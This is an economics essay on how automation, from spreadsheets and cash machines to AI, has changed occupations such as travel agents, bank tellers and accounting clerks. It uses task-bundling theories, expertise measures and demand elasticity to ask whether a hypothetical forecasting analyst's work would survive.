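Online booking let travellers compare fares and buy tickets without an agent. Employment in American firms that arrange travel peaked at 339,300 in 1997 and had fallen to 256,200 by 2003, according to FRED. Government counts of travel agents themselves, reproduced by the travel news site Skift (2013), fell from 111,000 in 2007 to 73,000 in 2012. Recessions and the attacks of September 2001 account for some of the decline. Airlines also stopped paying agencies a flat commission, as the careers site Vault notes. Online booking may have led to that change, since an airline that can sell directly to passengers has less need to pay agents.

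Travel agents kept the work of advising on unusual trips and rearranging plans that go wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* counts 61,500 of them in 2025 and projects almost no change by 2035. Rosen (2016), in *Government Numbers Miss Strong Growth In Agent Market*, reported an industry estimate that the official count left out at least 40,000 independent contractors. Even with 40,000 added, the 2025 figure would be lower than the official count for 2007, which may also have missed some contractors.

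The number of travel agents on LinkedIn rose 63% between 2024 and 2025, according to The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business*, which suggests a recovery. This is hard to reconcile with the bureau's flat forecast, unless many of the newcomers sell trips as a sideline. The rise also suggests that some travellers who could book for themselves would rather pay someone to do it.

### Asking the same questions of each case

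The table compares all five occupations on the same questions and lists tellers twice. "Demand" means demand for what the customer ultimately wanted, such as a telephone call or a trip.

| Case | Did a necessary task stay with people? | Did it stay in the same occupation? | Did customers start serving themselves? | Did demand grow? | How long did it take? | What happened to jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
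| Accountants, spreadsheets | Yes, choosing and interpreting the calculations | Mostly | Partly, since managers could run their own figures | Yes, though the cause is disputed | Decades | Grew roughly in line with all jobs until 2019 |
| Typists and secretaries, word processors and PCs | Yes, typing and organising | Typing moved to other workers; secretaries kept some organising | Yes, managers typed their own letters | Probably, but hard to measure | Over 40 years, and continuing | Typists down 86% since 2000, secretaries almost 40% |
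| Telephone operators, mechanical switching | Not for local calls; yes for long-distance calls and enquiries | Yes, for fewer and more experienced operators | Yes, callers dialled | Yes | Minutes in an exchange, about 60 years nationally | Young operators down 50–80% in a city |
| Bank tellers, cash machines | Yes, problems and sales | Mostly | Yes, for cash and deposits | Yes, with many more branches | About 30 years | Roughly stable |
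| Bank tellers, online and phone banking | Yes, but for fewer transactions | Partly, since advice went to other staff | Yes, for most routine banking | Not for branch visits | About 15 years, and continuing | Down 30–43% |
| Travel agents, online booking | Yes for complicated trips, no for simple ones | Yes | Yes | Yes for travel, no for agents | About 15 years | Down nearly 50% from 2000 to 2012 |

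The occupations that held up were the ones customers still had to go through to get what they wanted. Bank customers in 1995 still needed a branch for much of their business, and clients still needed an accountant to tell them what the figures meant, but a traveller buying a simple ticket no longer needed an agent. Knowing that an occupation will still have something to do isn't enough to predict whether it will hold up, because people kept some necessary work in every case. Growing demand wasn't enough either, since Americans made more telephone calls and took more trips while the operators and agents who used to arrange them lost their jobs.

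The right comparison for the monthly cash forecast depends on what the managers do once software handles the seven hours of arithmetic. If they still bring their questions to the analyst, she is in the accountant's position. If they choose the assumptions themselves in a spare half-hour, they take over the judgement from her, just as typing passed from typists to the people they had typed for. If they ask an AI system for the finished forecast and act on it, she is closer to a travel agent whose customers only wanted a cheap flight.

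It would be easy to make too much of this pattern.

Four yes-or-no questions allow 16 combinations of answers, but the table has only six rows, so other rules fit just as well. For example, changes in the law helped both occupations that held up. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act helped accountants, and the deregulation that encouraged banks to open branches helped tellers. On that reading, federal and state legal changes may have mattered more than the work the technology left for people.

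The cases are not independent either, since personal computers affected several of these occupations at once. They are also the ones people remember and study, which tend to be occupations that ended dramatically or survived unexpectedly. Five occupations are enough to refute a general claim, such as that growing demand always protects jobs or that automating a job's main task always destroys it, but we can't use them to estimate how likely either outcome is for the next occupation.

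### Evans's objection to exposure scores

Many researchers score every occupation for exposure (the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up) instead of picking comparison cases. In *Predicting AI job exposure* (May 2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that such scoring is mostly futile. He proposes testing the method on the past, and gives three cases it would have got wrong.

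Evans's first case is the certified public accountant. Anyone scoring occupations for exposure to computers in the 1970s would have put accountants near the top, but their number went up. Cheaper analysis led people to do more of it, and eventually different kinds. The second case is the newspaper journalist. The internet barely changed journalists' tasks, but it destroyed the local monopolies on classified advertising that had paid for their work. The third is the taxi driver. Evans worked in the mobile industry in the 2000s, when people talked constantly about location data, and he recalls nobody suggesting that it would transform taxis.

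Evans also doubts that anyone can describe a job completely enough to score it. Researchers often rely on O*NET, the US government's database of job descriptions. He says it treats administering a family trust as comparable to running a trading desk at a quantitative hedge fund.

The accountant is the weakest of his three examples. The profession grew for decades, but between 1987 and 2000 it probably grew slightly more slowly than the workforce, so a forecaster who took high exposure to predict below-average growth would have been reasonably accurate. The journalist and the taxi driver are stronger examples, because neither a list of their tasks nor the questions in the table would have revealed the danger to their jobs. Anyone using the table should also ask what pays for the job and whether AI could take that away.

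The best reply to Evans, which he considers himself, is that a forecast can be right about a group of occupations even if it is wrong about some of them. Past projections give this reply some support. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had correctly expected many clerical occupations to grow slowly or shrink as computerised equipment spread through offices. Several large clerical occupations grew faster than projected, but the general direction was right, and office support's share of employment kept falling for decades afterwards. The forecast for secretaries can therefore still be useful even if medical secretaries are an exception.

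Evans answers that nobody knows in advance whether the exceptions will be bigger than the rule. Someone who predicted in 1995 that the internet would destroy the value of physically distributing media would have been right about the direction, he says, but the effects were quite different for record companies, newspapers, television and film studios. Half the occupations on a list of jobs exposed to AI might be unaffected, while large groups not on the list are transformed.

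In clerical work after 1980, the rule outweighed the exceptions. But word processors were already in offices when the bureau's forecasters wrote, an advantage that Evans's imaginary forecaster of 1995 lacked. The bureau had the same advantage with travel agents. In the mid-2010s, long after travellers had started booking online, it projected 65,400 agents for 2024, and its count for 2025 was 61,500. Forecasts like these extend a change that has already begun. An exposure score made before employers have reorganised their work is based on much less information, and it is better evidence about a large group of occupations than about any one of them.

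## Finding which tasks remain and who can do them

Suppose two businesses each spend ten hours a month on a cash forecast, seven on arithmetic and three on judgement, and both buy the same software to do the arithmetic. At the first, a clerk did the arithmetic and an accountant made the judgements, so the clerk loses all her work on the forecast and the accountant keeps hers. At the second, one analyst did both, so she keeps the three hours of judgement. The outcomes differ because the businesses had divided the same tasks into jobs differently.

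A list of an occupation's tasks doesn't show whether an employer can take the automatable tasks away from the person who does them now or how many people could do the tasks that remain, and a forecaster needs to know both.

### What holds a job together

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with only two tasks, the fewest a job can have and still be split. In the cash forecast, these would be the arithmetic and the judgement. AI can help the analyst with the arithmetic while she remains responsible for the whole forecast, or it can do the arithmetic by itself while the employer pays a person only for the judgement.

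Which of these happens depends on how easy it is to separate the tasks. If they are easy to separate, the job is a weak bundle. The employer lets AI do the arithmetic alone and leaves only the judgement to the analyst, so each forecast needs less human work. People then lose work if customers buy few extra forecasts at the lower price. If the tasks are hard to separate, the job is a strong bundle. AI makes the analyst better at producing the forecast, but the employer still needs her for all of it, and she keeps more of what the customer pays. Garicano argued in a July 2026 talk that the real threat to workers is unbundling, not automation (summarised in Markus' Academy, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs*, 2026).

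Before AI, employers already had to decide whether to split jobs between workers. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) starts from the observation that a job's wage reflects its most expert task. An analyst paid $50 an hour gets that rate even while she copies figures. Giving the copying to someone cheaper saves wages, but then the next worker has to reconstruct what the last one did. Suppose a clerk did the seven hours of copying for $25 an hour. The business would save $175 but lose $50 for every hour the analyst spent working out where the clerk's figures came from, so splitting the job would save money only if that took her less than three and a half hours.

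In Gans's model, AI can change this result without automating either task. If it summarised the clerk's work so well that the analyst needed two hours instead of four, splitting the job would cost $100 and save $175. Automating a task splits a job when the machine has a standard interface that anyone can use, but it can widen a job when running the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the context. Even a strong bundle doesn't protect everyone. At the business with two workers, the accountant may run the software herself because she knows what the figures mean, so the bundle would preserve her job but eliminate the clerk's.

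*The task is not the job*, an essay in Garicano's newsletter Silicon Continent, gives another reason why separating tasks is expensive, which is that often nobody knows in advance which ones a customer will need. A call about a small bug may reveal a much worse problem with the account, and passing the caller back and forth between a machine and a person takes time. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that coordinating these switches would cost too much.

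Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist, who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. An analyst who copies customers' payments into the forecast every month may notice that a customer has started paying late, and choose a more cautious assumption. Sharing work between AI and a person also complicates liability. If a document drafted by AI and signed by a person turns out to be wrong, it is hard to say whose contribution failed, and banks and regulators want someone they can hold responsible.

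Garicano considers bookkeeping clerks' jobs weak bundles and accountants' jobs strong ones, because accountants apply tax law to particular clients and carry the legal risk. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% probability that the work of accountants and auditors would be automated. About a decade later, Garicano notes, the United States had 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected their number to grow 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall 6%. This is strong evidence against the 94% estimate but weaker evidence for the theory of bundles, because Garicano classified both occupations after it was already clear how they had fared. The 1.6 million is also only slightly above Morgan Stanley's count for 2000. Liability may mean that a firm still needs an accountant to sign its work, but that wouldn't protect many jobs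 if software let one accountant check and sign the work that ten used to do.

### Steps that go to the machine together

Most tasks in an office job follow one another, and their order affects which ones people keep. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If she asks AI to draft the report, she can also have it find the data and run the analysis in the same request, and still check only the report. The paper calls such a run of steps a chain.

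It can make sense for AI to do a step as part of a chain even if a person should do that step when it stands alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI gets each step right nine times in ten, that checking a finished report takes 30 minutes, and that the worker makes the AI start again whenever she finds a mistake. If AI only drafts the report, she spends an average of 33 minutes checking. If it also does the step before, the chance that everything is right falls to 81%, and her average rises to 37 minutes. Adding the earlier step to the chain therefore adds less than four minutes of checking, while doing it by hand would take her 20. But if she had to check that step separately, for another 30 minutes, doing it by hand would be quicker. She would also do better to keep the step if AI got it right only six times in ten, because checking the whole chain would then take 56 minutes on average.

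Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on what people use Claude for. The government's job descriptions don't record the order of tasks, so the researchers used business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order, and separately had a language model order each occupation's tasks. In both sets, the steps that AI did were next to each other far more often than would be expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do a step if it did the neighbouring steps, when compared with similar steps in other workflows. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work when those steps were scattered.

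The clustering alone is weak evidence because neighbouring steps tend to be similar. Comparing similar steps in different workflows is more convincing, although people in some occupations may be keener on AI and use it for everything.

This matters for the cash forecast because some of the three hours of judgement fall between two steps that AI can do. The analyst chooses her assumptions after collecting the figures and before calculating the result. An employer might therefore let AI choose the assumptions too, even if the analyst would choose better ones, and leave her to check and explain the finished forecast.

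### One bank and two job designs

After a company automates some tasks, managers have to decide how to group the rest. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied this decision at one of the 20 largest American banks, which they called Cabot Bank. They interviewed staff and managers over 15 months and spent about ten hours watching people work in each of two departments. In 1994 the bank had introduced a system that photographed cheques as they passed through a sorting machine, so that staff could look at an image on a screen instead of searching for the paper cheque. Software also read the amounts on the cheques, and by 1999 it could read 57% of them.

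The deposits department, downstairs, processed 2.8 million cheques a day. A proof machine operator there used to handle a batch from start to finish. She removed the staples, keyed in each amount, compared the total with the deposit slip and tracked down any errors. When software took over reading some of the amounts, managers followed the equipment supplier's standard plan and divided the remaining work into three jobs. Preparers removed staples, keyers typed in the amounts the software couldn't read, and balancers looked for errors.

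The department upstairs dealt with exceptions, such as overdrafts and requests to stop a payment. At first, each clerk had a narrow job. If a customer wrote a large cheque without enough money in the account and then tried to stop it, three clerks might each look for the same piece of paper in a box, and the bank might charge two fees by mistake. Managers asked the clerks what irritated them about their work, then made each clerk responsible for every exception on a set of accounts.

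| | Deposits, downstairs | Exceptions, upstairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | One operator did every step for a batch | Separate clerks for signatures, stopped payments and overdrafts |
| Jobs after | Separate preparers, keyers and balancers | One clerk handled every exception on an account |
| Staff needed for the same work | 67, then 53 (per million cheques) | 650, then 470 (per 65,000 exceptions) |
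| Hourly pay before, in 1998 dollars | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay after | $9.51 for preparers, $11.00 for balancers, up to $13.50 for the best keyers | $13.50 |

Reorganisation accounted for 120 of the 180 positions lost upstairs. Managers reorganised the department before the images were available, and the staff it needed fell from 650 to 530. The images then reduced that number to 470, though managers might not have reorganised without the prospect of the new system. Turnover was high enough that the bank laid nobody off.

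The two designs fit the theory of bundles fairly well. Downstairs, images made it easier to pass work from one person to the next, and so easier to split the job. Upstairs, knowing about one exception on an account helped a clerk understand the others. A clerk who saw a stopped payment, for example, would know to expect a mistaken overdraft. But neither design was inevitable. Other banks installed the same technology and kept the work on exceptions split into narrow jobs, while the vice-president at Cabot wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs".

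The jobs upstairs also went to different people. High school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost positions, but managers started looking for recruits who had shown initiative in solving problems, which favoured college graduates. The rise in pay from $10.64 to $13.50 is somewhat exaggerated, because the first figure leaves out the fifth of the staff in more responsible grades and the second includes them.

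This is only one bank, but it shows a problem with predicting from a list of tasks. A list drawn up in 1993 would have shown that both departments were about to lose much the same work, reading and moving paper, but not that jobs would become narrower in one department and broader in the other.

Employers will face similar choices with AI. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI has begun to read the scans. The hospital could ask its radiologists to both advise other doctors and supervise the AI, or it could hire a specialist to supervise it. Combining the tasks rewards people who are good at both, while splitting them rewards people who excel at one. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann argue that when a machine takes over one task, the others become more important, so the effect on pay depends on each worker's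 mix of skills. A radiologist whose strength is talking to patients would gain more than an equally paid colleague whose strength is reading scans.

### Measuring who can do what is left

Even when an employer doesn't split up a job, its pay depends partly on how many people can do the remaining tasks. Autor and Thompson base their model on this idea. They rank tasks by the expertise required and assume that a worker can do only tasks at or below her own level. Everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't do, so the hardest of these determines who can enter.

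Suppose expertise runs from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along the scale. An occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6 is open to 40% of workers. In the model, machines take over the easiest expert tasks first and work upwards. When they reach 0.5, the same 40% still qualify, but each of them gets more done, and their pay rises. When the machines reach 0.6, the only tasks left are ones anybody can do, such as greeting customers. The whole workforce now qualifies, more people enter the occupation, and pay drops to the level of unskilled work. So automation raises the occupation's pay until it removes the last expert task, and then pay falls abruptly.

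In real occupations, machines don't always take over the easiest tasks first, so Autor and Thompson tested a more general prediction that removing an occupation's easier tasks raises its pay and lowers its employment relative to other occupations, and that removing its harder tasks does the opposite.

To measure expertise without having anyone judge each task, Autor and Thompson looked at how rare the words in its description were. Specialists develop words for things they discuss constantly and other people seldom mention. "Luminance" is almost a thousand times rarer than "color" in a guide to word frequencies compiled from 60,000 samples of text. Autor and Thompson averaged the rarity scores of the words in each task, then the scores of the tasks in each occupation. Proofreaders came out a quarter of the way up the ranking and electricians three-quarters of the way up, which seems reasonable.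 The method works less well for experts whose tasks sound vague. Descriptions of executives' work use phrases like "improve efficiency" and score low, and among managerial occupations, those with higher scores tended to pay less.

Autor and Thompson next compared the government's descriptions of occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find out which tasks had gone. The descriptions almost never used the same words for the same task, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to convert each one into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Similar tasks have similar numbers, however they are worded. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to decide how close two tasks had to be to count as the same. They counted 1977 tasks with no match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no match in 1977 as added.

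The example of filing clerks shows a weakness of this method. The method counts punching data onto cards as a removed task and entering data into a computer as an added one, though many people would call this a single task done on a new machine.

Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise in required expertise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ) predicted 18% higher pay, and a rise one-tenth as large predicted a 5% fall in employment. A 10% increase in the number of tasks predicted 14% more employment and about 3% higher pay. Raising the expertise an occupation requires therefore resembles a cut in the supply of its workers, while adding tasks resembles an increase in demand for them.

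These are correlations, and employers may give expert tasks to occupations that are already gaining for other reasons. So Autor and Thompson also used only the 1977 descriptions to calculate how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules. The results correctly predicted the direction of later changes in pay and employment, which makes it more plausible that automation caused them.

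For most occupations, though, the effect was small, because measured expertise changed so little. In clerical occupations, it rose by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade. Over the whole period, that would predict a pay rise of about 2%, but clerical pay rose by roughly 15%. The model also failed for four occupations that nearly disappeared, including telephone operators. It assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but if almost no tasks remain, it hardly matters how many people can do them.

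### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of occupations that both involved a lot of routine work in 1980. The table's task descriptions come from their plain-language account in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026).

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What software took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Complicated stock tracking and price calculations |
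| What remained | Difficult reconciliations and problem-solving | Mainly counting and stocking |
| Employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62m to 1.11m (−32%) | 0.54m to 1.48m (+175%) |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |

The inventory clerks fit the theory well. Online shopping must explain much of the growth in their numbers, but rising demand alone would normally push pay up. Their pay fell while the average for all workers rose by about a quarter, which suggests that many more people could now do the job. Harford's warehouse picker, whose headset gives her one tiny instruction after another, is an extreme case of the same change.

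Automation's effect on a job can also reverse. Autor and Thompson point out that Amazon's stock systems removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, and that its robots may now remove the physical part, leaving fewer jobs that are more technical and better paid.

The accounting clerks are a harder case. Removing easy tasks from a job doesn't disqualify anyone who could already do the hard ones. In the formal model, employment in such an occupation stays constant, though it falls relative to occupations that have opened up to everyone. Yet the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that saturated demand for bookkeeping is another possible explanation. In that case, faster work would have reduced the number of clerks needed, whatever expertise the job required. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that customers respond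 strongly to lower prices.

Saturated demand doesn't obviously explain why pay rose, which is the best argument for Autor and Thompson's explanation. But average pay can rise without any individual getting a raise, if employers keep their most experienced clerks and stop hiring beginners. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what the job pays, but their data weren't precise enough.

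Travel agents raise the same problem. Silicon Continent reports that their employment has fallen more than 60% from its peak, while average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes the rise in earnings to the remaining agents' move into luxury trips and planning fees. The average could also have risen because lower-paid agents left.

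### Did the clerks' work gain or lose skill?

Cooper and Taylor (2000), in *From Taylorism to Ms Taylor*, came to the opposite conclusion about accounting clerks in Britain. They drew on Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who argued that managers break skilled work into simple pieces so that workers need less skill and have less control over it. This way of organising work came from Frederick Taylor, an engineer who wanted managers to collect what workers knew, turn it into rules and move all "brainwork" to a planning department.

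Cooper and Taylor traced the clerks' work from the mid-nineteenth century and examined more than 1,000 job advertisements in the Glasgow *Herald* from 1974 to 1996. They concluded that most people who worked in accounting had become less skilled, and that the extra pay bookkeepers once earned for their skill had almost disappeared.

The advertisements are useful evidence of what employers wanted from new clerks, but they came from one newspaper and provide little evidence about people who stayed in the same job for years. The theory is also hard to refute, because Cooper and Taylor treat the loss of skill as a tendency over decades that local conditions can interrupt or reverse. They expected junior and middle-ranking qualified accountants to lose their jobs next, but the number of accountants kept growing until 2019, at least in the United States.

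The two accounts are partly compatible, because Autor and Thompson measure expertise, whereas much of Cooper and Taylor's argument is about autonomy, and a job can gain one while losing the other. For example, a clerk might spend her day on discrepancies that the software couldn't resolve, which takes more knowledge than adding up columns, while the software sets the order in which she handles them. Splitting up a job can also affect the people in it differently. Downstairs at Cabot Bank, the preparers who removed staples needed less skill and earned less than the old proof machine operators, while the best keyers earned more.

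The real conflict is over pay, since a 39% rise for accounting clerks doesn't suggest that the reward for skill was disappearing. But the rise is less impressive given Autor and Thompson's own figures, which show that women's average pay rose by about 40% over the same period. Bookkeeping has long been mostly women's work (in Britain, women held about three-quarters of clerical accounting jobs in 1998). American accounting clerks earned about 5% more than the average working woman in 1980, and about the same margin more in 2018. Their pay did improve relative to that of all workers, from about 19% below the average to about 10% below.

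It is plausible that the remaining clerks needed more expertise than before and had less freedom in using it. Their pay rose about as fast as women's pay in general, so the rise is weak evidence that employers valued their skills more.

### What a count of exposed tasks leaves out

Arithmetic takes 70% of the hours spent on the cash forecast, so the analyst who does the whole forecast would have a score of 70% for exposure to software that does arithmetic. At the business that divides the work, the clerk would score 100% and the accountant zero, and their average, weighted by hours, would also be 70%. The average alone wouldn't show that the software would change the analyst's job but eliminate the clerk's.

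Gans says it is a mistake to treat a job like a checklist and cross out the tasks exposed to AI, as if what remained were just a smaller amount of the same job. Similarly, Amodei's remark that people will do the last 10% of a job leaves out what that 10% consists of. A worker may become more valuable if everything else depends on it and she can now give it her full attention. But if it consists of forwarding the AI's report to a manager, almost anyone could do it. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that even completely automating a task can lead to either layoffs or more hiring, depending on how many tasks the job has and how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

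The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), suggests that people find the checklist convincing when they apply it to jobs they understand less well than their own. He suspects that few of us could divide our own job into tasks whose automation would automate the whole job. His example is radiology, where employment was growing even though he knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI. This example may only show that the task lists are incomplete. Garicano includes talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases in the radiologist's bundle of tasks, and a test of how well AI reads scans covers none of these.

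How automation affects an analyst who does the whole forecast depends on which tasks it takes over. A spreadsheet does the arithmetic and leaves her the tasks that require the most expertise, so few other people can compete for her job. An AI system might instead learn to choose good assumptions, leaving her to get missing figures from other departments and read out the result at a meeting. Many more people could do that job, and Autor and Thompson's findings suggest it would pay less, even if businesses hired more people for it.

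Some economists expect AI to have this second effect widely. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) project that AI will reduce wage inequality by letting less skilled workers do tasks that once required more skill. They expect adoption costs, which are highest for those workers, to limit the reduction. Under this projection, pay would fall for an analyst who has spent years learning to choose assumptions.

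## Estimating whether cheaper work creates enough new demand

When a monthly cash forecast takes less work, an analyst who still makes all the judgements in it stays as busy as before only if people order many more forecasts. Spreadsheets led people to do a great deal of analysis that nobody had done before, but it is harder to tell how much more they did and who did it.

### What people did with cheap calculations

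For *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (1984), Levy interviewed people who had been using electronic spreadsheets for a few years. One was Don Jackson, a Cincinnati accountant whose clients were mostly small businesses. When a client asked, for example, what would happen to a billing plan if the interest rate went from 15% to 18%, a spreadsheet cut the work from 20 hours to 15 minutes. Few small businesses would have paid for 20 hours of an accountant's time to answer a question like that.

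Much of the new analysis therefore replaced guesses rather than paid work. Bob Frankston, who wrote VisiCalc's code, told Levy that people used to guess and "now they feel obligated to run the numbers". Quartz's *Dan Bricklin invented the spreadsheet—but don't hold that against him* quotes Bricklin describing his competition as "the back of the envelope". Executives who used to get quarterly updates could now get them monthly, weekly or even daily, and companies began to track things they had never measured, such as individual truck drivers' performance.

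Some of the uses were also new. Allen Sneider, the Boston accountant, built a model for a client who was thinking of paying $12 million for an artificial turf factory. They could change the wages, the mortgage rate or the number of production lines and see the results. Executives used spreadsheets to search for takeover targets. A restaurant owner tried 15 scenarios before deciding against an expensive renovation, and a congressional staff member checked how ordering fewer tanks would affect a budget. Frankston attributed some of VisiCalc's popularity to people with very small businesses, such as renting out an apartment. Goldstein also mentions doctors who used spreadsheets to calculate anaesthesia and a casino that used them to work out where to put its slot machines.

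Levy talked mostly to enthusiasts and to people who sold spreadsheets. His examples are convincing evidence that people found new uses for calculation once spreadsheets made it easy, but they don't show how many analyses people did before and after. The size of the increase matters because demand may not grow enough to make up for the time saved. Evans points out that people will probably do more discounted cash flow analyses, a standard way of valuing a company, if each one takes 30 seconds instead of a week. But a 40-hour week contains 4,800 periods of 30 seconds, so someone who was paid only to do the calculation would need 4,800 times as many orders to fill the same hours.

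### How many more forecasts the analyst has to sell

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. After a price cut, customers spend less in total if elasticity is below one, the same if it is one, and more if it is above one. At zero, they buy the same amount as before for less money. The Jevons paradox, which Evans calls "applied price elasticity", is the case where elasticity is above one.

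Suppose software cuts the seven hours of arithmetic in the cash forecast to half an hour, which the analyst spends importing and checking figures. With her three hours of judgement, a forecast now takes 3.5 hours instead of 10 and costs $175 instead of $500. Her total hours stay the same only if customers buy 2.86 times as many forecasts (10 ÷ 3.5).

If the elasticity is one at every price, cutting the price by 65%, from $500 to $175, raises sales to 2.86 times their former level. Sales rise by more than 65% because elasticity describes the response to a small price change, and the full cut is equivalent to about 105 successive cuts of 1%, each of which raises sales by about 1%. For any constant elasticity ε, the total hours for each forecast formerly sold are 10 × 0.35^(1−ε).

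| Elasticity | Forecasts sold for each one sold before | Total hours | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.69 | 5.9 | $296 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 10 | $500 |
| 1.5 | 4.83 | 16.9 | $845 |

The calculation assumes that the forecasts are as good as before, that the analyst still earns $50 an hour, that she makes all the extra forecasts, and that the software costs almost nothing. It also assumes that the price falls by as much as the labour cost, which often won't happen. Levy heard about an accountant who finished a rush job on his spreadsheet in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days, and sent it to the client, who praised him for working overtime. If he also billed for the overtime, the price didn't fall.

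If the analyst's employer passes on only half of the saving, a forecast costs $337.50, and her total hours fall from 10 to 6.3 even with an elasticity of 1.5. Her hours fall by the same amount if the employer passes on the whole saving but used to charge $1,000 per forecast, half of which covered rent and other costs that the software doesn't affect. This is because the price again falls by only 32.5%.

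Law firms show how far prices can depart from labour costs. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the largest American firms' revenue grew 13% in 2025 although their billable hours barely changed. In the paper's model, AI can raise the prices of the most expensive firms. As AI improves what cheaper firms offer, the most price-sensitive clients switch to them. The remaining clients are less sensitive to price, so an expensive firm earns more by charging more and selling less. The data can't separate this effect from a change in the kind of work these firms do, and much of the movement between firms began before generative AI.

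The number of hours per forecast may change too. A business that switches from quarterly to monthly forecasts needs three times as many, which would be just enough to keep the analyst busy. If it switches to daily forecasts, it needs far more, but her assumptions will barely change overnight, so she may spend only minutes on each forecast. But managers who know that the arithmetic is quick may ask for ten scenarios in every forecast, and she has to choose assumptions for all of them.

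### Cloth, steel and cars

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) used the same reasoning to explain two centuries of employment in American manufacturing. In a competitive industry, if output per hour rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1%. Sales then rise by ε%, where ε is the elasticity of demand, while each unit needs 1% less labour, so employment changes by about ε − 1 percent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

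Employment in cotton cloth, steel and cars grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, but later fell. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more than three times as much labour. Broad-cloth weaving still employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 by 2011. Steel employment fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same years. Trade explains some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of them to technology and changing demand.

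Bessen's explanation is that people value some uses of a product much more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy a first set of clothes. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes and then curtains, until there is little else they want to make from it and further price cuts add little demand. He estimates, very roughly, that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. His model matches the history closely, but that is partly because he estimated its demand curves from that history.

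A single elasticity can therefore be badly wrong when the price falls a lot. In one of the demand curves Bessen considers, elasticity is proportional to price. The table applies this curve to the cash forecast, starting from an elasticity of 1.5, and compares the result with that of a constant elasticity.

| Price of a forecast | Hours per forecast | Elasticity at that price | Total hours if elasticity falls with the price | Total hours if elasticity stays at 1.5 |
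|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| $333 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| $175 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 16.9 |
| $50 | 1 | 0.15 | 3.9 | 31.6 |

The analyst's hours would have grown with the first price cuts, peaked at a price of $333, and then fallen below where they started. Someone who studied only the first cuts might have expected her hours to keep growing, reaching 16.9 at $175. Forecasters most want an answer in a technology's first years, but those years are poor evidence about what happens once the price has fallen much further.

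It is hard to know where office work is on this curve. Analysis has been getting cheaper since 1979, so businesses may already have most of the ordinary forecasts they want. If so, demand will respond less to AI than it did to VisiCalc. But the new kinds of analysis that Evans describes would be new products with their own unmet demand. Bessen expected demand for AI that served the same markets as earlier software to be about as elastic, perhaps slightly less, and thought wholly new applications were much harder to predict. He limited his argument to ten or twenty years because markets might be saturated after that.

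### Who does the extra analysis

Bessen's rule for jobs also assumes that the extra output needs the same workers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explicitly states that the Jevons paradox raises demand for an occupation only if demand responds strongly to price and technology can't easily replace the worker. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with AI. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4.

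Even without AI workers, customers may do the extra analysis themselves. In the early 1980s, the chief financial officer of the insurer Connecticut Mutual wanted information that his experts were struggling to provide. He took an Apple computer and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, and on Monday he showed them how he had got it himself. "He'd cut the chain," a colleague told Levy. The experts all came to learn VisiCalc the following week, so they kept a role, but he no longer depended on them for every answer.

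In the cash forecast example, an elasticity of 1.5 means that people make 4.83 forecasts for every one they made before. The analyst needs to make 2.86 of those 4.83 to work the same hours as before. If managers make more than about two-fifths of the forecasts themselves, she loses hours even though the total number of forecasts has grown.

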